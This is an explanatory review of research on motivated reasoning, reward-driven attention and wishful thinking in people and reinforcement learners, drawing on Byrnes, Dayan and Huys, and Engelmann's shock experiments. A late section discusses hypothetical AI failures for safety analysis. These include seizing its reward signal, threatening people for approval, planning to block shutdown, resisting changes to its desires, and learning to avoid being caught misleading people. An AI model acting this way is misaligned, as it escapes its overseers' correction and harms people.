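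Dayan and Huys acknowledge that the optimism depends on where the estimates start. If the estimates started at $-1$, the agent would almost never continue and would remain too pessimistic. The habit of stopping therefore tends to preserve the agent's initial assumptions.

While the agent could stop unwelcome trains of thought, its average reward was higher and it spent 55 per cent of its time among good thoughts. When Dayan and Huys removed this inhibition after learning, that share fell to 50 per cent, the average reward dropped to slightly below zero, and bad endings surprised the agent much more unpleasantly. An agent that avoids a subject can thus do well while knowing little about it, and its ignorance harms it only when something forces it to keep thinking about that subject.

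Stopping also had a drawback, because every bad thought in the model had a link to a good one. When the agent could strongly favour links with high values, it sometimes did better without stopping at all, since it could follow those links to the good thoughts. Similarly, the designer who refuses to think about how the widget might fail never works out how to fix it.

### An experiment on planning past a loss

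Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, looked for this kind of stopping in people. They showed 46 volunteers six boxes on a screen. Pressing one of two keys moved the volunteer from one box to another and won or lost a fixed sum. Most moves won or lost 20 pence, a few won 140, and a few caused a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the volunteer's group. After learning the layout thoroughly, the volunteers had to find the most profitable sequence of between two and eight moves.

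One three-move route led through the large loss, then a loss of 20, then a gain of 140. For the group that could lose 140, this route totalled $-20$, the same as another route that avoided the large loss, and the volunteers reliably chose the other route. For the group that could lose only 70, it totalled $+50$, and the volunteers took it when those three moves were the whole problem. When the same moves came later in a five-move problem, the volunteers tended to avoid the route and missed the gain.

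To explain the choices, Huys and colleagues assumed that a planner might stop looking ahead after any move and count everything beyond that point as zero. If $q$ is the probability of stopping, the value of taking action $a$ in box $x$ is

$$Q(x,a) = r + (1-q)\max_{a'} Q(x',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate gain or loss and $x'$ is the next box. They estimated one value of $q$ for large losses and another for all other moves. In 40 of the 46 volunteers, the probability of stopping was higher after a large loss. The groups did not differ detectably in how much they pruned, even though the habit cost nothing when the loss was 140 and cost the most when it was 70. A volunteer who was simply saving effort in a sensible way should have pruned less when it became expensive.

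Dislike of losses didn't explain the result. The volunteers weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but even in a model that allowed for this, including the extra stopping after large losses improved the fit. The best model predicted 91 per cent of the choices, compared with 77 per cent for a model with full planning.

The best model also included an attraction to boxes that had led to rewards in the past. From one box, volunteers could lose 20 to reach another, from which the next move won 140. They did so more than 90 per cent of the time when they had enough moves left to win the 140. With only one move left, they still did so about 40 per cent of the time, although the other key would have won them 20. This is what one would expect if they valued a box partly for the rewards it had led to before, even when they could no longer reach those rewards.

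The evidence for stopping is indirect, because Huys and colleagues inferred it from key presses. The task was also demanding. According to *Bonsai trees*, an early abstract on the same task, people chose optimally more than 70 per cent of the time with up to three choices left, but no better than chance with six or more. As Huys and colleagues had expected from the theory, volunteers with more signs of mild depression stopped more often after large losses. However, the study did not measure serotonin, and a later one, *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (2022), did not measure any brain chemistry.

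The volunteers also erred in the opposite direction from the simulated agent, although both put a neutral guess in place of a future they hadn't explored. The simulated agent's estimates were too high because its unexplored futures were mostly bad. The volunteers missed a reward that came after the loss, so they valued the route too low. Avoiding unpleasant thoughts can therefore make an agent reject a good plan that has an unpleasant step.

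### Why people see lions but leave tax problems alone

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks why reward distorts some kinds of thinking but not others. Ordinary reinforcement learning should make a traveller who is mauled in Lion Country less likely to plan such trips. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant. If the visual cortex learned in the same way, it would learn not to recognise lions, and the next lion would eat the traveller. Alexander concludes that reward trains the parts of the brain that choose behaviour but does not train the parts that work out what is there in the same way.

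Some activities involve both perception and behaviour. A person who glimpses a yellowish blob has to turn their head to find out whether it is a lion. Most people would turn, but people who suspect that they are behind on their taxes often dread opening their budgeting program, and their finances get worse. Alexander speculates that the brain handles an unfamiliar subject like tax partly with machinery that reward can train. If the brain's handling of tax were entirely trainable, people could teach themselves that their taxes were done, and no official letter would convince them otherwise. Even if it were only 5 per cent trainable, they could still learn not to check. He explains political bias in the same way, since reward could influence which sources people consult and how readily they make excuses for bad news.

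His readers raised several objections, which he collected in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. One, called Fox, argued that he had misunderstood reinforcement learning, because a learner compares the actions available in its current situation. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, and an accurate belief about the lion helps the learner choose. Another reader, Phil, added that a ruined day is much better than being eaten. On this view, reward could in principle train the visual cortex to see lions. People leave tax letters unopened because the pain of opening one outweighs the benefit they expect, and they probably underestimate the danger of ignoring it.

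Alexander replied with two examples. While dieting, he visited friends who sometimes left brownies on the kitchen counter. He wanted to avoid seeing any, but part of him wanted to check, so he looked at the edge of the counter and avoided the part where the brownies were most likely to be. An ideal reasoner wouldn't search that way. His other example is an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but doesn't plan to sell before retirement. A green arrow feels good and a red one feels bad, yet the investor never starts seeing red arrows as green, even though the mistake would go unpunished.

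The second example is strong evidence against the view that later consequences alone keep perception accurate. Alexander concedes that reward might still train vision in general, so that changing the perceived colour of one arrow would damage too much else. Byrnes's account explains the arrow more simply. Prediction errors train the investor's perception, so the arrow stays red, but reward influences whether the investor looks. We would therefore expect people to check the price less often when they fear it has fallen.

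A reader called Gabriel, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, objected that people remember terrible events very well. A brain that simply learned to avoid unpleasant thoughts would not do this. He suggested that the thoughts competing for attention have a salience of roughly

$$\text{probability of being right} \times \text{value if right}.$$

If an agent scores ideas by multiplying their chance of being right by their value, an idea with a 10 per cent chance and a value of 100 scores 10 and beats one with a 90 per cent chance and a value of 5, which scores 4.5. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate, but it leads to motivated reasoning when a person gets little feedback about the probability, as in politics, and the value mostly determines the score.

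Other readers asked whether avoidance was an error at all. Refusing to look at a lion won't keep it away, but a person may escape a lecture by avoiding a neighbour's eye. Sincere believers are also more persuasive, so evolution may have favoured people who believed what suited them. Alexander answered that this explains why people would be biased, but not how. The genome has only about 20,000 genes, most of which do basic jobs in cells, so a special system for self-deception would be hard to encode. Reinforcement learning already exists and would produce the bias without any added mechanism.

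Byrnes agrees that evolution may have strengthened the bias, but he suspects that it would appear even in an AI designed from scratch. An AI that can use its intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking can also direct it towards what it wants to find. An AI that cannot direct its thinking this way would avoid the problem, but in 2023 he doubted that such systems, among which he counted GPT-4, could do innovative science at a human level. He also expects a sufficiently capable AI to notice that accurate beliefs are useful and to learn habits that correct for the bias, as some people do.

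### Worry

A parent whose child has missed a curfew imagines one disaster after another, such as an injury, an arrest or a murder. This looks like brainstorming. According to the coconut model, the parent would either stop at once, because the thoughts are horrible, or secretly want the child to come to harm. Byrnes accepts that this is a counterexample and explains it by a different mechanism.

In his account, attention can be voluntary or involuntary, much like movement. People voluntarily attend to something because doing so has positive valence. Involuntary attention has other causes. He thinks that the signal from an itchy arm, for example, travels through the brainstem and acts directly on the pathways that control attention, bypassing the reward system. While the itch lasts, almost every available thought is about it. The person can discard an unpleasant thought, but the next one has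 to satisfy the same constraint and may well be the same thought again. He suggests that anxiety restricts the parent's thoughts in this way. Each thought still has negative valence, but the generator produces no alternatives.

Dayan and Huys simulated a simple case related to this idea. They removed the inhibition and made the agent restart more often from low-value thoughts, much as depressed people tend to recall unpleasant memories. In the most extreme case, the agent spent only 27 per cent of its time among the good thoughts. It dwelt on bad thoughts because something other than their appeal determined where it started.

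A reader of Byrnes's series suggested a simpler design, in which the agent estimates the benefit of thinking further about something and attends to whatever offers the most benefit for the effort. A terrible possibility can then be worth thinking about because there might be a way to prevent it. This explains why people work on frightening problems without needing a separate mechanism for anxiety. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) similarly uses the value of information to direct planning.

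The proposal has more trouble explaining the widget example. Looking for flaws before production is often the most useful thing a designer could think about, so an agent with accurate estimates of usefulness would do it willingly. Such an agent would also stop worrying about a missing child once further thought could no longer help, but the parent at the window goes over the same fears all evening. The proposal can explain both cases only if the estimates are biased. The reader who made it conceded that Byrnes's version might fit motivated reasoning better.

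Byrnes's version is harder to test because it is more flexible. It can explain both why someone avoids an unpleasant subject (valence) and why they can't stop thinking about it (involuntary attention). Predicting which will happen requires some independent sign of which mechanism is at work. If anxiety could serve as that sign, a designer who feels anxious about the widget should keep returning to its possible flaws, while one who merely finds them embarrassing should think about something else.

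## What ground-truth training corrects and what it leaves alone

People can steer their attention towards welcome thoughts, but they still run into unwelcome facts. Someone who opens an empty wallet stops believing there is money in it, and someone who eats a bad meal finds the restaurant less appealing. How well such feedback protects an agent from wishful thinking depends on which parts of the agent each kind of feedback trains and how often it applies to the thoughts that need correcting.

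### Why one signal can't train everything

*Reward Is Not Enough* (Byrnes, 2021) explains the need for separate training signals with a thought experiment. A deity redesigns the human brain so that whenever something very bad happens, a single rule adjusts connections throughout the brain to make that thing less likely in similar situations. Ned, a camper with this brain, wakes in the outback to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards, camping there appeals to him less, as the deity intended. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

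Byrnes concludes that much of the brain must learn from something other than the main reward signal. He thinks that low-level sensory areas learn purely by predicting their input, and that some higher visual areas get a separate reward for finding important things, whether good or bad. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which compute the main reward, seem not to learn. Byrnes thinks this makes sense, because if they learned to maximise a signal they also computed, they could simply raise it.

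A drawback of this arrangement is that the parts can disagree. Byrnes describes reaching a narrow footbridge over a ravine and turning back, even though he knew it was safe, because his brainstem reacted as if it weren't.

Ground-truth training also solves only one of Ned's two problems. If his visual system learns by prediction, he will go on recognising spiders. But reward still trains his actions, including opening his eyes, so he may learn to keep them shut.

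Songbirds need separate signals for a different reason. Suppose a hard-wired circuit rates how good a young bird's song sounds. The part of the brain that controls the notes should get more reward when the song is better. The part that decides whether to practise or look for food should get more reward for practising when the song is bad, because a poor singer needs more practice. A single signal can't do both. Rewarding improvement won't work either, since a bird that sings badly and improves slowly would get little reward for practising and might give up. According to Byrnes, the two parts evolved to receive different signals.

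Byrnes's title answers *Reward Is Enough*, a paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Rich Sutton of DeepMind. He thinks the paper's claim is trivially true if evolution counts as the learner and reproductive success as the reward, since evolution did produce perception and language, but mostly false of animals learning within their own lifetimes. He acknowledges that Silver and his colleagues might call a system with several training signals a more sophisticated kind of reinforcement learning, in which case much of the disagreement is about terminology.

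The AI safety researcher Abram Demski draws a similar distinction from the mathematics of learning in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019). A forecaster who predicted sun and sees rain knows which prediction was wrong and what would have been better, but someone whose business loses money doesn't know which decision to blame or what another decision would have earned. Learning to act is therefore harder than learning to predict. Demski suggests that agents learn to act by first learning to predict how well things will go and then using those predictions to judge their actions.

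He calls the predicting part "incorruptible", because it must not start producing whatever predictions bring the most reward. John Holland's classifier systems, an AI method from the 1970s, show what can go wrong. Small rules passed credit to the rules that had activated them, so that it flowed back along useful chains. Some rules became parasites, gaining credit by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves.

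Demski is not happy with such a strict division. An agent has to decide what is worth predicting and how much computing power to spend on it, but the protected part isn't allowed to consider these practical questions. He labels this part of his essay intuition and conjecture.

A critic is a predictor, because it learns from the gap between its forecast and the outcome. But it only gets outcomes for what the agent actually does, so the acting part's choices determine what the critic can learn.

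### How quickly an error shrinks

Suppose a critic overrates a plan by 2.5. This is about how much it would overrate the best-looking of a hundred equally good plans if its errors had a standard deviation of 1. Each time the agent carries out the plan and the steering subsystem supplies the true value $R$, the critic moves its reading $c$ a tenth of the way towards it:

$$c \leftarrow c + 0.1\,(R-c).$$

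After $n$ tests, the remaining excess is

$$2.5 \times 0.9^n.$$

The critic's overestimate of the plan falls below 0.25 at the 22nd test. If the agent finds out the true value only one time in ten, it has to use the plan about 220 times to get the same correction. If it never finds out, the critic will keep overrating the plan by 2.5.

A higher learning rate would need fewer tests, only four at 0.5. But outcomes usually depend partly on luck, and a higher rate also makes the critic's reading shift more with each lucky or unlucky outcome. If outcomes vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, the reading keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 0.58 at the higher rate and 0.23 at the lower one. These fluctuations are new errors that selection can exploit.

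### Four conditions for a useful correction

Ground truth corrects a critic well if it comes soon, comes often, reaches the thoughts the agent selects, and doesn't depend on where the agent looks. The arithmetic above shows why frequency matters. The other three conditions follow from how credit assignment works.

Credit goes to whatever thought is active when the brain assigns it, so timing matters. Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's television, when somebody punches him in the back. His brain has to turn his attention to the pain before it assigns the credit, or the programme will remind him of back pain. Longer delays need special machinery, as when an animal that feels sick comes to dislike what it tasted a few hours earlier, about the time a poison takes to act. Byrnes connects this to a finding by Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) that taste neurons in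 the insular cortex stay in a distinctive chemical state for several hours after firing, which marks them for credit. A marker that lasts a few hours would not help with the choice of a career, whose results take years to arrive.

The correction also has to cover the thoughts the agent selects. Bakshi and Bose's scorer passed its accuracy test but still misled the robot arm, because the planner selected plans unlike those in the test. Correction can also miss the framing that made a plan appealing. Suppose someone goes to the gym because "I'll keep my New Year's resolution" sounded good. Once there, they are probably thinking about the noise and cold. The concept of the gym may lose some of its appeal, but the thought about the resolution keeps its high score because it isn't active. It can then make the next unpleasant plan appealing too. Byrnes doesn't discuss this case, but it follows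 from his rule.

The empty wallet meets all four conditions. People open their wallets often, see the contents at once, and get direct evidence about what they would like to believe. They can avoid looking only until they have to pay for something.

Byrnes's other everyday example, in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, is that most people don't deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella. Rain may come hours after the mistake, but it comes often enough for people to learn from it, and it falls whether or not they have looked in the bag. Byrnes thinks such experiences train habits of thought as well as beliefs. Getting wet makes the habit of checking more attractive, so people learn to check even when they may find the umbrella missing.

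Political beliefs meet almost none of the conditions. A voter who is wrong about the effects of a tax rarely suffers for it personally, and any effect comes years later, mixed with many others. Friends react to the voter's opinions immediately and consistently. The voter's learned critics can therefore become very accurate at predicting which opinions will please people without getting any better at predicting which are true. Byrnes suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could help a little if they became more popular.

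One-off, irreversible plans fail in another way. Someone who emigrates for good cannot avoid discovering what the new country is like, but they discover it only once, after the decision. At a learning rate of 0.1, that discovery reduces an excess of 2.5 to 2.25, and the person won't emigrate again to get the other 21 tests. A long visit or earlier moves between cities can teach them something beforehand, but only to the extent that those experiences resemble emigrating.

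### Overrated plans get tested and avoided ones don't

An agent carries out the plans that its critics rate highly, so it tends to discover when they have overrated a plan. It doesn't discover when they have underrated one, because it doesn't try that plan.

In a simple example, an agent has a hundred equally good plans and always uses the one its critic currently rates highest. The critic's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each use brings exact feedback, which lowers that plan's rating until another plan overtakes it. After about 470 uses, on average, no plan is overrated by more than 0.25, and the agent has used each of the most overrated plans a couple of dozen times. About half of the plans were underrated to begin with, and the agent has tried none of them, because the corrected plans still score slightly above the true value that all the plans share.

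The calculation treats each plan separately. Real plans share concepts, so correcting one may correct others too, and an agent that sometimes tries a low-scoring plan at random will discover some of its mistakes. But the asymmetry remains as long as the agent uses the readings to choose. It is harmless here because the plans are equally good, but if the best plan is underrated, the agent may never find it.

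The agent does not always underrate the thoughts it avoids. It stops collecting evidence about them, so their ratings tend to stay where they were when the avoidance began, as in Dayan and Huys's simulation.

Ground-truth training also leaves some chosen thoughts uncorrected because the agent never acts on them. For example, a person can enjoy planning a novel every evening for twenty years without writing it and finding out what readers think.

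### Choosing the evidence

The world model seems safer than the critics because it learns from sensory input, whether or not that input is pleasant. But the agent's choices influence that input, as in the search for stories about violent socialists, and Byrnes calls this a loophole.

A small calculation shows why more evidence doesn't solve this. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the available evidence favours a belief. The agent looks at all of the favourable evidence but only at a fraction $q$ of the rest. The share of favourable evidence in what it sees is then

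$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}.$$

If the evidence is evenly divided and the agent looks at every favourable item but only one in ten unfavourable ones, about 91 per cent of what it sees is favourable. An honest learner that treats this sample as representative will estimate that about 91 per cent of all the evidence is favourable, and seeing ten times as much evidence selected the same way will make it more confident in that wrong figure.

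An agent that knew how selectively it chose its evidence could correct for the bias. Of the 55 items it saw, 50 would be favourable and 5 unfavourable, so it could recover the even split by counting each unfavourable item ten times. But this requires the agent to think about how it chose its evidence, which it has a motive to avoid. Reweighting also fails if the agent never looks at any unfavourable evidence.

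The calculation also applies to critics. A critic can forecast accurately in every situation the agent chooses to enter and be badly wrong about the rest. Measuring the critic's average error during normal use would miss this, because the agent doesn't enter the situations where the critic is wrong.

### When a critic learns from its own forecast

For much of the time, the steering subsystem has no evidence about how a plan will turn out, and the critic learns from its own slightly later forecast. Byrnes sets out this arrangement in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, which he last revised in 2024. The error in his toy model then becomes

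$$c(t+0.3)-c(t).$$

Every term in this expression comes from the agent itself. While the thought stays the same, so does the critic's score, and the error is zero whether that score is 4 or 1.

When one thought leads to another, the critic learns to move its reading of the earlier thought toward its reading of the later one. Suppose the vague idea of writing a novel reads 1 and regularly leads to a vivid picture of the finished book, which reads 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the vague idea reads 3.7 after 22 repetitions, as long as the picture's reading stays at 4. The person hasn't written a page, so the process that removed nine-tenths of an error in the earlier example has here only closed nine-tenths of the gap between two forecasts.

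The critic's rating of the picture may not last, because the critic also learns from what follows it. If the daydream usually ends with the washing-up, the critic will learn to rate the picture lower. Fantasies can therefore lose some of their appeal without being tested in the world. But each forecast has only moved towards another forecast, and the chain is no more accurate than the forecast at the point where ground truth enters.

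Some forecasts also cause the signal they predict. One critic forecasts physiological arousal, and in the right conditions the forecast alone can trigger it. Byrnes uses this in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) to explain fears that persist despite many harmless experiences, which Scott Alexander calls trapped priors. If the idea of spiders causes strong arousal, a harmless garden spider does too. No hard-wired circuit detects that this spider doesn't warrant the reaction, so nothing contradicts the forecast. Thousands of encounters may fail to change it, though carefully designed exposure therapy can.

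Other signals combine a measurement with a forecast. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes gives the example of the thought "I'm going to eat a salty cracker". A critic forecasts salt, and the brainstem, which can sense directly that the body is short of salt, responds to the thought with a positive reward. The need for salt is measured, but the salt itself is only forecast until the person eats the cracker. Byrnes sees such signals as a possible compromise for AI, because a planner needs many rewards a second to guide its thinking, while people can supply real feedback only rarely and at some expense.

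### Signals that a thought can trigger or silence

Letting thoughts trigger rewards and punishments has an evolutionary advantage, which Byrnes explains with another spider example in *Social drives 1* (2025). The genome can build a circuit that issues punishment when it detects a large spider in the field of view, but it can't build one for "I have reason to believe that there is a spider behind me", because that belief consists of learned concepts. If thoughts couldn't trigger punishment, the belief would still be frightening at first, since it resembles seeing a spider. But no punishment would follow it, so the critic would learn to tell the two situations apart and stop forecasting anything bad. A person who saw a spider could then feel better just by shutting their eyes.

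His solution puts a learned critic before the reward as well as after it. This critic learns from visible spiders but also responds to the thought of hidden ones, and its response leads the steering subsystem to issue real punishment. A person can no longer avoid the punishment by shutting their eyes, because they still believe the spider is there.

Now the punishment depends on a thought, so the agent can avoid it by thinking about something else. The correct response to the spider is to move away from it, but the agent can also stop the punishment by no longer believing in the spider or by becoming absorbed in a book.

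Byrnes's most fully developed example is sympathy. He proposes an innate drive that makes it pleasant when a friend or an admired person seems happy and unpleasant when they seem to suffer. Believing that a friend is suffering is enough to trigger it, even from a distance. The genome can't refer to a friend's happiness any more than to a hidden spider, so the drive relies on a learned critic that detects when the person is thinking about somebody. Brainstem circuits that respond to faces, voices and touch train this critic.

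In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes argues that sympathy needs special machinery. Others hold that it doesn't, because someone else's happiness resembles one's own, so liking one's own leads to liking theirs. Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to attach different feelings to similar situations. If a friend's happiness brought no reward of its own, training would gradually remove any appeal it had gained from the resemblance.

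Since the drive makes other people's suffering unpleasant, it motivates people to help. It equally motivates them to keep the drive from responding, and Byrnes lists several ways to do that. People can look away, literally or by thinking about something else. They can attend to the sufferer in a way that doesn't register as thinking about a person, for example by concentrating on a deformity or seeing the sufferer as an automaton with no feelings. They can see the sufferer as an enemy, whose pain is pleasant, or as too unimportant to cause much reaction. Or they can persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine.

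More training wouldn't fix this kind of avoidance. When somebody looks away from a beggar and feels relieved, the critics have predicted the relief correctly, and experience confirms the prediction. The problem is the training signal, which depends on how the other person seems to the observer. Psychologists have tested such avoidance in experiments, but Byrnes bases his list on everyday observation and his own theory of the circuit.

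He finds it harder to explain why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that people enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate, because others would admire them for it. Anxiety can also hold their attention against their will, as with the parent at the window. Love and a general drive to think about other people may account for the rest. All of these compete with the relief of looking away, so whether someone pays attention will depend on who they are and who is suffering.

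People think about distant friends far more often than they hear those friends cry. The critic could learn from each of those thoughts that nobody is there, and sympathy would fade. Byrnes suggests that sympathy persists because this critic learns only when the senses detect an actual person. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts.

He illustrates the result with a supernatural being who offers him a series of bargains. On the first day, pressing a button would put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien in an unreachable part of the universe and save 100,000 people from HIV. He presses it. By the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his wife a small bubble tea. Nobody would find out, but he refuses because thinking about the aliens hurts straight away. An AI whose reward depended only on visible behaviour would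 get no such immediate penalty. If it benefited from breaking a small rule and wasn't caught, training would make rule-breaking more attractive, and it might go on to do worse things.

A reader objected that the example makes human beings look too good. The reader argued that for most of history people tolerated slavery while watching slaves suffer, so much of modern compassion must come from culture and reasoning, which reach the critics through learning. That history is too sweeping, since the slaves themselves did not tolerate slavery, but it does show that seeing people suffer is far from enough to guarantee sympathy. Byrnes could reply that slave owners saw their slaves as less than people, which is on his list. That would explain why sympathy failed but not how it later spread, and the reader's explanation of the spread is at least as good as his.

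### When the critics match the reward too well

Byrnes thinks that perfectly accurate critics would be dangerous, although everything so far suggests that critics should learn the reward as accurately as possible. He uses himself as an example. He has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would cause very intense feelings, but he feels mostly indifferent when he imagines taking it. His world model has learned about the drug from reading, but his critics hardly respond to secondhand information. They would respond strongly to the drug itself, which is why people become addicted by taking cocaine rather than by reading about it.

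His critics predict reward inaccurately, and the error protects him. If they scored every plan by the reward it would bring, the plan to take cocaine would score very highly before he had ever tried it.

The equivalent for an AI is taking control of its reward signal. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. Some rats pressed it for 24 hours without eating, drinking or resting, and collapsed. An AI might overwrite the number in its memory that records its reward. If its reward depended on people's approval, it might threaten their families to get it. A critic that predicted reward perfectly would give such plans excellent scores.

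An agent that takes control of its own reward could be dangerous if it can plan. It would foresee that people would find the fault and switch it off, so a plan to take control of the reward and stop anyone from interfering would score higher than a plan to take control alone. The agent would then have reason to prepare before anyone noticed.

Training doesn't automatically lead this far. Byrnes compares credit assignment to a demon in an agent's head that edits its desires. If the agent expects a reward of 10 from something and gets $-5$, the demon makes that thing less desirable. Because the demon doesn't understand the world, it adjusts whatever the agent was thinking about, which is usually food or friendship rather than the reward signal.

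The demon also works only when there is an error to correct. A child learns early that sweets are rewarding. Years later, the child learns that certain brain signals accompany the pleasure, but the concept of sweets already predicts the pleasure, so no error remains and the signals gain no appeal. Byrnes therefore expects an agent to want higher reward as one thing among many, as most people want to feel good. His account also implies a limit to this protection. If the agent once got the reward without the sweets, the old concept would no longer predict it, and the demon would have an error to correct.

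An agent can try to prevent that. Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't come to crave them, which he calls deliberate incomplete exploration. This keeps his critics from learning from the experience, much as avoiding opposing arguments keeps a person's world model from learning from them. An AI could do the same to keep good desires from being corrupted or bad ones from being corrected, so whether the method is good depends on the desires it protects. Byrnes expects most capable agents to resist changes to their desires. For example, someone working to prevent nuclear war would turn down a drug that made them content with the world as it is. He treats this as a strong tendency with exceptions, because people do sometimes welcome such changes.

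Byrnes doubts that designers could prevent wireheading by stopping training at a single time, before the critics learn to rate it highly, because the critics may learn a bad lesson before the good one. For example, an AI that should learn not to mislead people finds that they get annoyed when they catch it. "Don't get caught misleading people" fits that experience better than "don't mislead people" and is no harder to learn, so stopping early would preserve the wrong rule.

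Ending training also leaves the critics unprepared for anything new. Suppose an AI has learned to value helping people, and after training ends it meets an unhappy, deeply religious man who might be happier without his faith. Talking him out of it would match some of what the AI associates with help and conflict with the rest. A person would keep imagining the conversation and noticing how it felt, drawing on innate social drives each time. The AI has no such drives, so its critics would give the idea whatever score their old associations happened to produce. Byrnes considers this the main danger of too little correction, and gaming the reward the main danger of too much. He says he has no good way to avoid both.

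## Experiments on wishful thinking in people

If Byrnes's theory is right, humans are the only working example of the agent he describes. Experiments on people can therefore show how much desire distorts such an agent's beliefs and what limits the distortion. Everyday behaviour is suggestive but hard to interpret. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found in 2013 that people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, tend to be reluctant to get tested and optimistic about their risk beforehand. They may be fooling themselves, or they may have misjudged the odds for some other reason. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change what people want to be true without changing the evidence.

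### A pattern that may bring a shock

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) used electric shocks to test for wishful thinking. Sixty people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and then said whether it tilted left or right. After the threatening tilt, which was sometimes left and sometimes right, they had a one in three chance of a brief shock within eight seconds, at a strength they had earlier rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. They could earn money for correct answers, but their answers had no effect on the shock, so the best strategy was to report the tilt as accurately as possible.

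Participants correctly identified 72.3 per cent of the safe patterns and 68.6 per cent of the threatening ones. The researchers used this gap to measure wishful thinking. The gap was about 8 percentage points on the hardest patterns and about 2.5 on the easier ones, where it could have been due to chance.

Three online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and varied the task. These are the gaps after adjusting for difficulty and pay:

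| Participants | Task | Threat | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 407 | Majority colour of 100 dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 |

In all four, the gap was larger when the pattern was harder to identify. The team also repeated the shock experiment with 50 more people and again found the main effect. The size of the effect varies a lot, and the researchers can't fully explain why. They suggest that people who volunteer for a study involving shocks may be unusually comfortable with shocks.

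The 81 per cent of participants who correctly said afterwards that only the pattern mattered had a gap of 8.3 points, about the same as the rest, so the gap does not seem to come from a mistaken belief that answers caused the losses. When no loss was possible, accuracy was between the figures for safe and threatening patterns, as one would expect if the threat pushed answers in one direction rather than simply making people careless.

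The effect of difficulty fits Byrnes's model, in which sensory input limits what people can think they are seeing. A blurry glimpse is consistent with both tilts, so valence can help determine which one people think they see.

The shocks and losses did not make participants less biased on later trials, even though each one proved within seconds that the threatening pattern had appeared. The feedback was quick and impossible to avoid, which are two of the conditions for a useful correction. But it didn't penalise wishful answers, because the shock or loss came whatever the participant had said.

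### Paying people to be right

Engelmann and colleagues started from a model in which people weigh the comfort of a belief against its cost. It predicts that the gap between beliefs about safe and threatening patterns will be

$$W = \frac{2\sigma qZ}{M+2\lambda}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is how prone the person is to anxiety, $q$ is the chance of a shock after a threatening pattern, $Z$ is how bad the shock would be, $M$ is the prize for accuracy, and $\lambda$ is how hard it is for the person to depart from the evidence. $\lambda$ rises as the evidence gets clearer, so wishful thinking should shrink when the pattern is clearer, and it did. Wishful thinking should also grow with the size of the threat and shrink as the prize rises.

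The results gave little support to either of those predictions. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made participants more anxious, but it increased the gap by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance. In the same experiment, raising the prize from 10 pence to £8 barely changed the gap, from 16.6 points to 17.0. Participants did care about the money, since they took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder when more was at stake. When the prize was £8, the bias cost them an expected 87 pence, or about ten minutes' pay on the website where they were working.

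Concentrating harder may not help much with a patch that has already disappeared, but the dot task gave people up to 40 seconds, so they could count the dots. Afterwards, 53 per cent said they had never counted, 38 per cent sometimes and 9 per cent always. Those who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who never did, and they showed no significant wishful thinking. This comparison is weak because careful people may have chosen to count. Those who sometimes counted provide better evidence, because their gap shrank when the prize rose from 5 pence to £10. But the researchers found this by dividing participants according to what they said afterwards, and the prize did not significantly reduce the gap in the group as a whole.

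The researchers therefore suggest a different model, in which people can deceive themselves without penalty up to a limit but can't go beyond it. Clearer evidence lowers the limit. A prize reduces self-deception only if it leads people to get clearer evidence.

The psychologist Ziva Kunda proposed a similar limit in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of earlier research. She argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a plausible case for it. People don't have time to build a case during a 150-millisecond flash, but in both situations the evidence limits how far they can believe what they want.

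Byrnes's account can explain why the prize did so little. A prize makes being right more attractive without making either tilt more attractive than the other, so it should motivate people to look harder but not directly change which answer appeals to them. The result for larger losses is harder to explain. If the valence of a thought is roughly an average over its parts, a loss of £5 should bias people more than a loss of 10 pence. Perhaps the size of the loss matters little once a thought's valence is negative enough for the person to drop it, but that is an explanation after the fact.

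### Losses and gains

A fifth experiment tested whether hope has the same effect as fear. Of 600 new participants, half started with £16 and lost 50 pence each time one type of pattern appeared. The others started with nothing and gained 50 pence each time one type appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. In the group that could lose money, the gap was about 14 points, similar to before. In the group that could gain money, it was about 5 points in the opposite direction, so people were slightly too pessimistic.

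This result is a problem for any theory in which an agent simply adopts the more pleasant thought, because "That was the pattern that pays" is a pleasant thought and should have had an advantage. The researchers suggest that some people were hedging, since reporting a pattern that didn't pay gave them a chance at the accuracy prize if they missed the gain. Consistent with this, the pessimism was small and not statistically significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking. But even these people did not show the wishful thinking that the possibility of a loss produced.

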